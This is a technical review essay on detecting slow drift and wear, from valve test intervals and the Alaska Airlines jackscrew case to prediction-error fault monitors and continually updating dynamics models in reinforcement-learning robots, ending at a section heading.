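Suppose a valve fails at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours always finds and repairs the failure. At a time t after a test, the probability that the valve has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when this number is small. The probability rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is

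λT/2

With a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), the average probability that the valve is in an undetected failed state is about 0.4%. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.04%.

More frequent tests aren't always better, because the equipment may be unavailable during a test. If each test takes τ hours, the total unavailability is about

λT/2 + τ/T

Total unavailability is smallest when the test interval T equals √(2τ/λ). For the valve and a two-hour test, the best interval is 2,000 hours, which gives a total unavailability of 0.2%. Testing every month would raise it to about 0.3%, mostly because of the time spent on tests.

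The formula also assumes that every test is reliable. If a yearly test misses each failure with a probability of 10%, independently each time, the average probability of an undetected failure rises from 0.44% to 0.54%. If instead the same 10% of failures escape every test, for example because a tool is the wrong shape, they remain until a more thorough overhaul. With an overhaul every ten years, the average rises to about 0.83%.

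A constant failure rate describes wear poorly, because failure becomes more likely as wear accumulates. For a part that wears, the test interval has to be short compared with the time between the first detectable damage and failure. The NTSB describes a standard rule that allows two complete inspection cycles before the predicted failure, so that one missed or badly performed inspection need not result in failure.

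For the jackscrew, this interval depends strongly on the rate of wear and the measurement error. The NTSB estimated that the threads would start to slip at about 0.093 inches of wear, which corresponds to an end play of about 0.100 inches if the starting value was 0.007 inches. With an accurate gauge, a mechanic can detect the problem once end play reaches 0.040 inches. If the gauge may read 0.030 inches too low, detection is certain only once end play reaches 0.070 inches. The table gives the longest interval that guarantees two checks between detection and slipping.

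| Wear per 1,000 flight hours | Accurate gauge | Gauge reads up to 0.030 inches low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 inches, the expected rate | 30,000 hours | 15,000 hours |
| 0.010 inches, roughly the average on Flight 261 after the last check | 3,000 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 0.015 inches, the fastest rate on a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft | 2,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

The airline's inspection interval of 9,550 hours looks safe at the expected wear rate but is far too long at the rates some aircraft actually experienced. On the Hawaiian Airlines aircraft, grit from a blasting process had contaminated the grease, and wear was faster than anyone had expected. An interval based on typical wear therefore mainly protects aircraft that wear at typical rates, which need the inspection least.

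The FAA defended its new interval of 2,000 hours partly because mechanics would also look for metal particles every 650 hours. This is a sensible addition because particles can reveal wear even when the gauge reading is wrong. Nine days after the crash, inspectors found metal shavings on two other Alaska Airlines aircraft, and both had more end play than the limit allowed. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that 2,000 hours might be too long, because wear could be even faster than on the Hawaiian Airlines aircraft and mechanics could miss a check or do it badly.

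### What field records can't show

An engineer can't calculate a detection delay without knowing when the fault began, and a working machine's records usually don't include this date. The NTSB concluded that the unusually fast wear on Flight 261's aircraft had probably started before the last scheduled lubrication in September 1999, but couldn't establish how many lubrications mechanics had missed or done badly. The end play in 1997 was already higher than expected. The damage could have gone unnoticed for several months or for more than two years, depending on when the fast wear started.

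Field records also leave out faults that nobody found. Five of the 19 nuclear plants in EPRI's survey reported no drift in calculated power. Some may have had accurate instruments and others may have had an error that no one noticed, but both would have given the same answer.

This gap can affect safety decisions. In 1996, Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between major maintenance visits after reviewing the records of five aircraft, and the longer interval automatically applied to the jackscrew check. The airline's component records showed no jackscrew replacement on any of its MD-80 aircraft, the family that includes the MD-83, until 1999. The NTSB criticised treating this lack of maintenance history as a reason to inspect less often. Mechanics who inspect less often find fewer faults, which can then seem to justify an even longer interval.

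The number of recorded faults depends on how thoroughly people inspect. Between 1996 and 1999, one specialist workshop received 42 to 59 jackscrews a year for overhaul. In 2000, after the FAA ordered checks of the whole fleet, it received 157. Airlines had removed 49 of these because the end play exceeded their limits, but the workshop measured end play above 0.040 inches on only 12. Some airlines may have used stricter limits, and others probably removed parts because of measurement errors. The increase therefore isn't evidence that jackscrews had started to wear faster.

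If two teams inspect a machine separately, their results can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undetected. Suppose the first team finds eight worn parts and the second finds six, including four that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's eight parts. If it also found half of all the worn parts, there are 12 in total. The teams found ten between them, so about two remain. This estimate assumes that a part missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. If both teams use the same faulty gauge, they will tend to miss the same parts, and the estimate will be too low.

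## Detecting gradual change with a fixed learned dynamics model

Since at least 2021, researchers have tested whether a learned dynamics model can also detect faults, usually with simulated robots. In most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026, the robot or its surroundings change suddenly. Results from the few that include gradual change roughly match what the engineering literature would predict, except that cumulative sums, which work well in theory, did badly.

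### Prediction error as a residual

A robot in these experiments follows a policy, a rule that chooses each action from the current sensor readings. A program usually learns the policy by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Researchers then fit the dynamics model, f, to recorded healthy runs. The residual is its prediction error, usually squared:

e(t) = ‖s(t+1) − f(s(t), a(t))‖²

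Here s is the state, a is the action, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared errors in all the state variables.

Squaring removes the sign of the error, which makes small faults harder to detect. Suppose the state has eight variables with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and a fault shifts one of them by A. The signed error of that variable provides evidence of A²/(2σ²) per reading, as before. The squared sum provides only about A⁴/(32σ⁴), which is 1,600 times less when A = 0.1σ. For the earlier drift of 0.001σ per sample, squaring raises the theoretical detection delay from 440 samples to about 1,200.

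A network's error also varies from state to state in ways that are hard to express as a formula. The error in Isermann's motor equation grows with the current in a known way, but a network's error depends on how much training data was near the present state and how predictable that state is, so it may jump whenever a robot's foot hits the ground.

Engineers can't derive the normal band from parameter tolerances either. They have to estimate it from healthy runs that they didn't use for fitting, so the band covers only the situations those runs included.

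The policy also complicates detection because it reacts to the fault. It may steer the robot into unfamiliar states where the model predicts poorly, which makes the fault easier to notice. Or it may compensate, like the oven's controller, and keep the robot in states that look normal.

The engineering results suggest three predictions for a monitor of this kind:

- It will detect a drift later than a step of the same final size, because the early part of a drift adds almost no evidence.
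- A threshold set at the worst healthy error will miss most of the drift, because the fault has to exceed the model's largest ordinary mistake.
- Tests on trends or windows of data will raise an alarm sooner than tests on single transitions (one state, one action and the next state), because they add up small deviations.

### A lander with slowly changing dynamics

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew directly compare a ramp with a step in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark from July 2026. They used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The policy receives eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. They fitted eight detectors to 30 healthy runs of up to 500 steps, then tested nine kinds of fault with 20 runs each. Every fault began a third of the way through the run, which left 334 steps to detect it.

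In the step version of the fault, the simulator multiplies every change of state by 2.2 from the onset. In the ramp version, the factor rises linearly from 1 to 2.2 over 200 steps and then stays there. With the factor at 2.2, the lander moves and turns more than twice as far per step as it should.

One detector is an ensemble dynamics model, a set of networks that each predict a range of possible next states. Its score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample drawn from these predictions, so a fault has little effect on the score as long as the new state still falls among the predictions. Another detector, which uses no dynamics model, computes features such as averages and spreads over a window of recent readings and compares them with healthy values.

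The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that a faulty reading scores higher than a healthy one (0.5 is chance). The false-positive rate is the share of healthy readings that score above a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

| Detector and measure | Step | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble model, AUROC | 0.927 | 0.869 |
| Ensemble model, false positives at 95% detection | 0.170 | 0.487 |
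| Ensemble model, average delay in steps | 297 | 326 |
| Windowed features, AUROC | 0.899 | 0.799 |
| Windowed features, average delay in steps | 27 | 81 |

Both detectors took longer with the ramp, as predicted. The ensemble had the highest AUROC of all eight detectors on both faults, and the windowed features had the shortest delay. After rising for 81 steps, the factor had reached about 1.5.

The ramp scores lower partly because the benchmark labels every reading after the onset as faulty. The first 17 steps after onset make up 5% of these readings, and over those steps the ramp raises the factor only to 1.1. A threshold that catches 95% of the faulty readings therefore has to catch some from a lander that is still almost healthy, so it also catches many healthy readings.

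The ramp isn't slow by engineering standards. The simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so the whole degradation takes four seconds. The figures also come from one environment, one policy and 20 runs per fault.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up from November, compared ramps with step changes in three environments, using ten policies in each. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up, and Breakout is a simplified video game. The ramp lasted 400 time steps in Breakout and 200 in the others. The table shows AUROC averaged over five levels of severity.

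| Environment | Ensemble, step | Ensemble, ramp | Windowed features, step | Windowed features, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.657 |
| Acrobot | 0.948 | 0.894 | 0.621 | 0.584 |
| Breakout | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.847 |

The ramp was harder to distinguish from healthy running than the step in every case. But the severity levels were chosen separately for each fault, so a ramp and a step in this table may not reach the same final size. The choice of detector mattered more than the shape of the fault. Windowed features were the best of 15 detectors on the Breakout ramp but not much better than chance on the Acrobot ramp.

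### A good ranking with almost no alarms

Mittag and colleagues counted a run without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, so an average delay of 326 steps is close to no detection. Over 20 runs, the difference adds up to about 158 steps, which a single run with an alarm at step 176 would account for.

The cause is the threshold, which for the ensemble model was the highest score on any held-out healthy transition. AUROC compares faulty readings with all the healthy ones, but this alarm goes off only when a reading exceeds the highest healthy one. If the error is normally about 1 but jumps to 50 when the lander's legs touch the ground, a fault that raises the ordinary error to 3 will produce readings above nearly every healthy one but far below the threshold.

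The healthy errors must have had such a long tail. If they were Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.927 would correspond to a shift of about two standard deviations. The largest of, say, 3,000 healthy errors would lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, so 5 to 10% of the faulty readings would exceed it. The step change would then usually set off an alarm within about 20 time steps, but it took 297. In their follow-up, Mittag and colleagues note that learned models' errors typically rise late in a run, particularly near its end or when the robot makes contact with something.

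The same problem occurred with a sudden fault in a robot arm. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, monitored an arm that picks up a ball and holds it at a target. They predicted the next 16 steps with DreamerV3, a widely used learned model, and averaged the errors. The smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was fetching the ball, then fell to 0.4. When they tripled the elbow's gear ratio, the smoothed error rose to only about 1.0. A threshold set at the healthy arm's peak error would have missed this fault, although a separate error in the predicted reward rose sharply.

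Lowering the threshold brings back false alarms. The follow-up study set nearly every threshold at the 95th percentile of healthy scores. The ensemble's delay fell to an average of 12.5 steps across four other faults in six environments, but about 5% of healthy readings set off an alarm. At one reading per second, that is about three false alarms a minute. The study reports no delays for drift, and neither study tested the ensemble with a threshold between these two extremes.

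A threshold can also vary with the model's uncertainty. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* raises the threshold where an ensemble of networks predicts more noise. Together with the method's rejection of unfamiliar readings, this reduced false alarms from 14% to 2% in a simulated two-tank system but raised missed detections from 21% to 44%. In a truck's exhaust system, false alarms fell from 14% to 4% and missed detections rose from 51% to 73%. The truck faults were introduced by swapping in faulty parts, so they were at full size from the start. A fault that grows from zero would probably be harder to detect, since it would stay below the raised threshold for longer.

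### Was the ramp hard because it was slow?

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues ran the step fault at five sizes and scored it with the ensemble model. This severity sweep helps separate the effect of slow growth from that of small size.

| Factor applied to each change of state | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
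| 1.9 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The ramp passes through all these sizes as it grows. If only the fault's size mattered, the ramp's AUROC should be roughly the average of the step's AUROC at each size, weighted by the time spent there. Linear interpolation between the values in the table, starting from 0.5 for no fault, gives an average of 0.78 over the 200 steps of the ramp. Including the 134 steps at full size raises the average to 0.84. The measured value was 0.869, so there is no sign that gradual growth itself made the fault harder to recognise.

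The delays fit the same explanation. If the step fault sets off alarms at a constant low rate, an average delay of 297 steps implies an alarm in about one run in five. If the ramp sets off alarms at that rate only once it reaches full size, its average delay should be about 328 steps, close to the measured 326. With 20 runs the match could be chance, but it suggests that the ramp went undetected mainly because it spent less time at full size, where the fault still rarely crossed the threshold.

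A detector that scores single transitions against a fixed model has no memory, so it can respond only to a drift's current size and not to its rate. It can miss a slow fault for a long time because the fault stays small. A detector that adds up evidence across transitions could use that time to detect the fault while it is still small.

### Windows against single transitions

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the windowed features took 81 steps to detect the ramp and the ensemble took 326. The shorter delay may not be due to the windows, because the thresholds also differed. Mittag and colleagues used a high percentile of healthy scores for most detectors, including the windowed features, and the maximum for the ensemble.

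Some of the windowed detector's alarms were probably also false. It could barely detect two of the other faults, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.49, yet its average delays for them were 73 and 225 steps. Its 81-step delay on the ramp is therefore weak evidence of early detection, though its 27-step delay on the sudden fault is more convincing.

A cleaner comparison in the follow-up changes only the window length. The paper's main detector uses one network to predict each transition forwards and another to predict it backwards. It scores each transition by comparing the difference between the two networks' log-likelihoods with the healthy value for that time step, then averages the latest scores. At medium severity, Mittag and colleagues found that averaging 20 scores instead of using only the newest raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

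This result is the opposite of the prediction, but all four faults in this test began abruptly: sensor noise, lost readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. Control charts with a long memory also lose their advantage when changes are large and sudden. This test did not measure whether a longer window would shorten the delay in detecting a ramp.

### Sensor drift in walking robots

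In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied gradual change much more thoroughly, though in the sensors rather than the dynamics. The experiments used four simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. After 300 healthy steps, an error in the velocity readings grew by a fixed amount ε per step for up to 700 steps. Hong tested 16 values of ε, with 80 runs per condition.

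The main detector smooths the prediction error and raises an alarm when it stays well above its healthy level for several steps in a row. In each environment, the share of runs with an alarm rose steeply from near zero to near 100% as the drift became faster. For HalfCheetah, the turning point lay between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings.

Hong describes slower drifts as absorbed into normal variation. But this seems unlikely to be absorption in the sense used in earlier sections, because neither the model nor the healthy baseline changed during a run. Over 700 steps, a drift at those turning points reaches a size of 0.2 to 2.8, and a slower drift stays smaller. A longer run would probably have revealed slower drifts, so the turning point depends partly on the length of the experiment.

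A one-step model can nevertheless hide a sensor drift, because the drift affects both the reading that goes into the model and the reading that the monitor compares with the prediction. Take an oven that loses 1% of its excess temperature per step, and a thermometer that reads b degrees too high, with b growing by c per step. The model starts from a reading that is b too high, so most of the offset cancels. The prediction error is

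c + 0.01·b

An offset of 10 °C changes the error by only 0.1 °C. If the oven lost no heat, the error would equal c no matter how large the offset became. The bias estimator shows the same pattern.

This may help explain why Hong found that Hopper needed the fastest drift for detection, about 0.007 to 0.012 per step, even though its model had the smallest healthy error of the four (0.002, compared with 0.163 for HalfCheetah). Hong concludes that a model's accuracy doesn't predict what it can detect, because environments differ in how strongly the prediction error responds to a drift.

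Larger networks didn't help either. For HalfCheetah, the healthy error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, but the turning point hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the detector dividing by the spread of the healthy error, which also shrinks. This explanation is incomplete, because dividing by a smaller spread should make the same drift easier to detect, unless the drift's effect on the error also shrank.

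In Hopper, the robot often fell before any detector raised an alarm. With a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, with no alarms. Hopper is an extreme case, because the robot fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. But the result shows that a drift can be too fast to detect as well as too slow, if the detector needs about 50 steps of data and the robot falls in half that time.

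Hong also tested an error that swings back and forth every 100 steps, and none of the detectors flagged it at any strength. Hong argues that the positive and negative halves cancel, but squared errors don't cancel. The error's small size is a simpler explanation for most of the result. At a strength of 0.01, the oscillation never exceeds 0.01, whereas a linear drift at the same strength reaches 7. At the highest strength, 0.5, the oscillation is about as large as some detectable linear drifts, so size may not explain everything.

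### Why cumulative sums did badly

Mittag and colleagues expected the cumulative sum to do well on lasting changes and on the ramp. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.495, no better than chance, and the ensemble model beat it on the ramp. In the follow-up, the cumulative sum scored 0.501 on the LunarLander ramp and 0.428 on the Acrobot ramp.

The cumulative sum in the follow-up probably performed poorly mainly because it ran on the state readings instead of the prediction errors. Scaling the dynamics changes how the lander moves from one state to the next, but the policy can still steer it through much the same states. A detector that measures how far each state lies from the healthy average scored only 0.545 on the sudden version of this fault in LunarLander, so the states held little evidence for the sum to accumulate.

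Healthy states also change during a run, because a lander starts high and finishes on the ground. Suppose a reading is half a standard deviation above its overall average for the last 100 steps of every healthy landing. A cumulative sum with a slack of 0.25 would then rise by 25 during each landing, which would hide the effect of a small fault.

This difficulty remains when the test is run on prediction errors. When Hong did this, the cumulative sum produced false positives in more than 95% of drift-free cases because the healthy error wasn't steady. The smoothed detector also had false-positive rates of 12 to 44% in Walker2d. Healthy error may be steadier in other systems. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, a 2026 continuation of Domberg and Schildbach's approach, uses a simple threshold because its two error measures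 stayed "largely flat" after training.

The evidence does not fully support Hong's conclusion that cumulative sums are fundamentally unsuited to the prediction errors of learned models. The test assumes that healthy readings have a known, constant distribution, but engineers can try to restore that condition by first subtracting the expected healthy error. Mittag and colleagues made such a correction for each time step in their own detector, which shortened the average delay by 16 steps compared with a single correction for the whole run. But neither they nor Hong tried a cumulative sum on prediction errors corrected this way.

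The correction is easy in these environments because every run starts over, so step 300 of one landing resembles step 300 of another. A pump that runs continuously for a year has no comparable steps, so its engineers would have to estimate the expected error for each combination of load, speed and temperature. Any mistake in that estimate would accumulate along with the errors caused by the fault.

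Adding up scores doesn't always help, even when they contain real evidence. The follow-up also tested DEXTER, a detector that computes many features of each state variable over a window, with and without a cumulative sum of its scores. On the three ramps, the cumulative sum lowered the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.657 in LunarLander, from 0.707 to 0.655 in Acrobot and from 0.801 to 0.744 in Breakout.

### Other tests of changed dynamics

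Domberg and Schildbach tested only abrupt changes. Besides the robot arm experiments, they increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walker and hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, and the prediction error rose clearly each time. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error, though they often showed up in single state variables. The real quadcopter also had a lasting mismatch in its vertical speed before they hit it, probably because it climbed more slowly than the simulated one. A monitor with a fixed model has to treat such a mismatch as normal, and a slow loss of climbing power could look much the same.

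Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, compared an agent's paths through a maze before and after a change in the probabilities of its movements. Despite the word "drift" in the title, the change wasn't gradual. They generated 1,000 paths at each of five fixed noise levels, so nothing changed within a batch. Most of their measures detected a difference from the maze without noise, but the measures didn't rise steadily with the noise. The average edit distance from the best path was 2.65 without noise and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 at successively higher levels. Someone watching for a trend could have missed the change or thought it had reversed.

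*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a changed environment broadly enough to include slow drift. Its method sets the alarm threshold from the ranked errors of healthy transitions, which gives a chosen confidence level. This controls how often healthy transitions trigger false alarms, but healthy data can't determine how often a slightly worn machine will exceed the threshold. The method also tests each transition separately, so it doesn't add up the evidence from a long series of errors just below the threshold.

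*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) combines the average over a whole run with a measure of similarity to the training data. It reports an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points over strong existing detectors. That figure pools different kinds of anomaly, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect a slow one. Averaging over a run could help with a small, lasting shift, but it would dilute a drift that became large only near the end.

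*ε-WM* (2026) tests slow drift as one of six patterns of change in two robot arms and a hopping robot. It measures how accurately a model predicts while adapting to the change, but not how soon a monitor with a fixed model would raise an alarm.

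## Learned models that keep updating while the system drifts

In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, the dynamics model stayed fixed while the lander changed. Many learning robots instead keep training on recent data. If such a robot wears slowly, its model should absorb the wear, just as the bias estimator absorbed a drifting sensor. The prediction error could then stay small even as wear took the robot well outside the conditions assumed in its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe to operate.

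Experiments from 2026 show that updating a model can preserve performance as a system changes, but they give much less evidence about whether anyone would still notice the change.

### A detector that ignores slow change by design

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, uses DreamerV3 to control a simulated two-legged walker and keeps training the model as the walker moves. A detector monitors the model's dynamics loss, which measures how much the predicted next state differs from the state the model infers after receiving new sensor readings. The detector takes one loss value every 100 frames of simulation, subtracts the mean of 100 earlier values and divides by their standard deviation. It adds the results to a cumulative sum with a slack of 0.5 and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 8.

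Yang chose a rolling baseline because the loss also changes as the agent learns, and with a fixed baseline that change would cause false alarms. Hong had this problem even with a model that had stopped learning.

When Yang doubled gravity, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later in each of three runs. An alarm after 200 frames uses only two values, so they must have averaged about 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline. An alarm after 1,000 frames requires an average of only 1.3 standard deviations. The detector raised no false alarms before the change, but each run had only 40,000 frames, or 400 values, before that point.

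After an alarm, the agent keeps only the newest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored transitions and trains the model on them. Yang compared this with keeping all the data and with replacing the learned dynamics model with an untrained one. The table shows the return (total reward per episode), averaged over three runs.

| Change | Frames after the change | Keep all data | Replace the model | Discard old data |
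|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor gain halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor gain halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data clearly helped after these large changes, but it hurt performance when gravity rose by only 50%. The agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716.

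The halved motor gain represents wear, but Yang applied it all at once. For the results in the table, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change, and reported the detector's own timing only for doubled gravity. The study therefore doesn't show whether the detector would notice wear, whether sudden or gradual. Yang left gradual drift to future work.

### How slow a drift can escape this detector

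We can estimate from the published settings which drifts the detector would miss. The baseline skips the newest few values, so its data are about 55 values old on average. The limit given earlier for a rolling baseline, kσ/L, is then 0.5σ/55, or about 0.009 standard deviations per value. With one value every 100 frames, the loss could rise by nearly one standard deviation every 10,000 frames without making the sum climb steadily.

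Just below this rate, chance alarms would still be common. The table uses a standard approximation for independent Gaussian values and ignores errors in the baseline. It applies once the drift has filled the whole baseline window.

| Rise in the loss per 10,000 frames, in standard deviations | Average gap between alarms, in frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900,000 |
| 0.09 | 940,000 |
| 0.45 | 74,000 |
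| 0.91 | 8,400 |

At a tenth of the limiting rate, the loss would rise by nine standard deviations over a million frames. The detector would raise about one alarm in that time, while a healthy robot would trigger half an alarm on average, so an operator couldn't learn much from the difference.

These rates describe the loss, but retraining may stop the loss from rising. Suppose a joint stiffens at a steady rate and the model trains on a fixed-size store of data. The model then lags behind the joint by a constant amount, so its loss rises to a new level and stays there. About 10,000 frames later, the baseline has risen to match it. An alarm is possible only while the loss is rising to that level.

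If the store of training data keeps growing, the average age of the data grows too, so the model lags further behind the system and its loss keeps rising. Keeping old data therefore makes the model worse but preserves some evidence of wear. Capping the store in response to an alarm would improve the model but make later wear harder to detect.

### Choosing which data to keep

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when an agent should discard old data. They began with a simple model in which the agent estimates one number by averaging N stored observations with noise σ. A fraction ρ of these come from before a change of size M. If the agent uses only the newest w observations, of which a fraction ρ_w is out of date, the squared error falls by

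(ρ² − ρ_w²)·M² − σ²·(1/w − 1/N)

The first term is the benefit of removing outdated data, and the second is the accuracy lost by averaging fewer observations. Discarding old data helps only when M is large enough for the first term to exceed the second. The formula assumes a single change between two fixed conditions and does not account for safety.

The experiments used the same simulated walker, with five runs per condition. The table compares training on the full history with training on the newest 10,000 transitions.

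| Change | Return with full history | Return with newest data |
|---|---|---|
| Motor gain halved permanently | 177 | 323 |
| One actuator disabled permanently | 232 | 404 |
| Motor gain alternating between full and half | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

As the formula predicts, whether discarding old data helped depended on the size of the change. In separate runs, discarding it raised the return by 68 when the gain fell to 50% of its original value but lowered the return by 154 when the gain fell to 60%.

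Only one of Yang and colleagues' tests included a lasting gradual change, a fall in ground friction from 0.7 towards 0.01. Using only recent data raised the return by 94 (standard error 58), and they concluded that they couldn't tell whether it had helped.

The reasoning behind their formula extends to a steady drift. If the quantity changes by c per observation, the average of the newest w observations lags by about cw/2, and noise gives it a variance of σ²/w. The total squared error is smallest when

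w = (2σ²/c²)^(1/3)

For the earlier drift of 0.001 per sample with a noise of 1, the window that gives the most accurate model is 126 samples long, and its average lags the system by 0.063. A CUSUM that tests for this steady error, with one false alarm per million samples, would take about 3,300 samples to raise an alarm, and by then the system would have drifted by 3.3 standard deviations. With a fixed and accurate baseline, the cube-root formula predicts an alarm after 440 samples, at a drift of 0.44. Choosing the window for accuracy therefore delays the warning by about 2,900 samples.

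### Two controllers tested under gradual change

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing real wear. It compares an agent that trains on all its past data with agents that either clear their data at regular intervals or keep only the most recent episodes.

Their guarantee concerns regret, the return lost in each episode compared with the best possible policy for the system as it is at that time. It assumes that all the changes in the dynamics over N episodes add up to no more than a budget P. Leaving out factors that grow slowly, an agent that clears its data every H episodes has a total regret of at most about

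N/√H + H^(3/2)·P

A long interval reduces the first term because the model has more data, but increases the second because more of the data are out of date. If P grows slowly enough, a suitable H makes the average regret per episode shrink towards zero. If wear continues at a constant rate, P grows in proportion to N, so no choice of H makes the average regret shrink towards zero.

Regret can also be low when a motor is severely worn, because it compares the agent with the best policy for that same motor. An agent that makes the best possible use of a nearly worn-out motor has no regret.

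Iten and colleagues prove that a model's error combines ordinary statistical uncertainty with a term for changes in the system during data collection. The model's estimate of its uncertainty includes only the statistical part. An agent can therefore assign high confidence to predictions based on a machine that has since changed, and a monitor that relies on this confidence could miss the drift.

In simulations of a pendulum and two robots, the maximum motor torque decayed exponentially from one episode to the next. At all three decay rates, the agents that discarded old data had much lower regret. Another test used a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park at a target. With full throttle, the best method was to slide into place. The maximum throttle began to fall at episode 14. By episode 30, the agent that periodically cleared its data could still park, but the one that kept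 everything failed.

This is good evidence that updating preserves performance under gradual change, including on real hardware. It also shows that updating can hide a fault. The agent that failed to adapt made it obvious that the car had changed, but someone who only checked whether the adapting agent's car reached its parking place could have missed the loss of throttle.

*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) describes a controller that limits how much its model can change in one update and keeps a margin from each safety limit. The controller is guaranteed to keep the system within the safety limits with a chosen probability, provided that the one-step prediction error and the estimation error both stay bounded while the model adapts. The limit on updates restricts only the model, so the guarantee relies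 on the assumption that the machine never changes too fast for the model to follow.

The margin grows with surprise, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the latest observation. If the model follows a slow drift closely, surprise stays low and the margin stays small. A small margin is reasonable as an allowance for prediction error, but it includes nothing extra for a machine that has changed a great deal since its designers analysed it.

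The method also requires update steps that shrink over time. If the drift never stopped, a model with ever smaller steps would fall further behind it, and its error would eventually exceed the assumed bound.

Their gradual test doesn't reach that point. In a simulated system with two state variables, the dynamics began to change at step 300, completed 63% of the change within 120 steps and then levelled off. The adaptive controller followed its target better than controllers with a fixed model. However, the final system was easier to stabilise in one respect, because without control, disturbances shrink by about 3% per step before the change and 7% after it. The test shows that the controller can follow a temporary drift, but provides little evidence about wear that makes a machine progressively harder to control.

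### When a safety guarantee runs out

Many guarantees for learned controllers assume that the model's error stays below some value ε. Suppose the error is e when the system enters service, and the system then drifts away from a fixed model by c per step. In the worst case the drift adds to the initial error, so the assumption fails after

(ε − e)/c

steps. A monitor can protect the guarantee only if its detection delay is shorter than this.

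*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes such an assumption. Its method checks each action an agent proposes and uses a backup policy if a model predicts too high a risk of breaking a safety rule. In one version, the agent learns the model by counting how often each action in each state leads to each outcome. The guarantee requires every set of predicted probabilities to be within ε′/H of the true one, where ε′ is the allowed error in the calculated risk and H is the number of steps over which the model checks for danger.

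Enough visits to every state and action will make the model accurate, but only if the system's probabilities stay the same. If they drift, old counts make the model less accurate.

Suppose a warehouse robot slips on 10% of its steps. If ε′ is 0.05 and H is 10, the model's slip probability must be within 0.005 of the true value. If the model starts with an error of 0.002 and tyre wear raises the true slip probability by 0.000001 per step, the guarantee lasts 3,000 steps.

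A monitor could count slips and compare their rate with the original one. Counting each slip as 1 and every other step as 0 gives a standard deviation of 0.3. If the monitor knows the original rate exactly, which makes its task easier, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100 million steps, the cube-root formula gives a delay of about 21,500 steps, and the guarantee would have failed long before then.

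The table also includes a drift a thousand times slower and a model that estimates the slip rate from the most accurate window of recent steps. The last column combines this model's lag and random error.

| Increase in slip probability per step | Steps until the fixed model's guarantee fails | Steps until the monitor's alarm | Best window for an updating model, in steps | Typical error of the updating model |
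|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3,000 | 21,500 | 5,600 | 0.0049 |
| One in a billion | 3 million | 2.15 million | 560,000 | 0.0005 |

With a fixed baseline, the monitor raises the alarm too late for the faster drift but in time for the slower one, because the slower drift has raised the slip rate less by the time of the alarm. The calculation assumes that slips are independent. If the floor's grip also varied from week to week, the slower drift could take much longer to detect.

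A rolling baseline removes this advantage. With a baseline 10,000 steps old on average and a slack of 0.25, the monitor's cumulative sum would not climb steadily under either drift.

The updating model also does better with slow drift. With the faster drift, even the best window gives a typical error of 0.0049, so the error would often exceed the 0.005 limit. With the slower drift, the error stays well below the limit for as long as the wear continues. Slow wear would never invalidate the guarantee if the guarantee depended only on the model's accuracy and the method kept recalculating its risks.

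But the guarantee also requires the backup policy to be safe enough from every starting state. After 100 million steps of the slower drift, the robot would slip on 20% of its steps instead of 10%. The model would predict this correctly, but there might no longer be a safe way to cross a ramp. Updating the model can't ensure that a safe action still exists, even though it keeps the model accurate.

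### Does adaptation protect the system or hide the danger?

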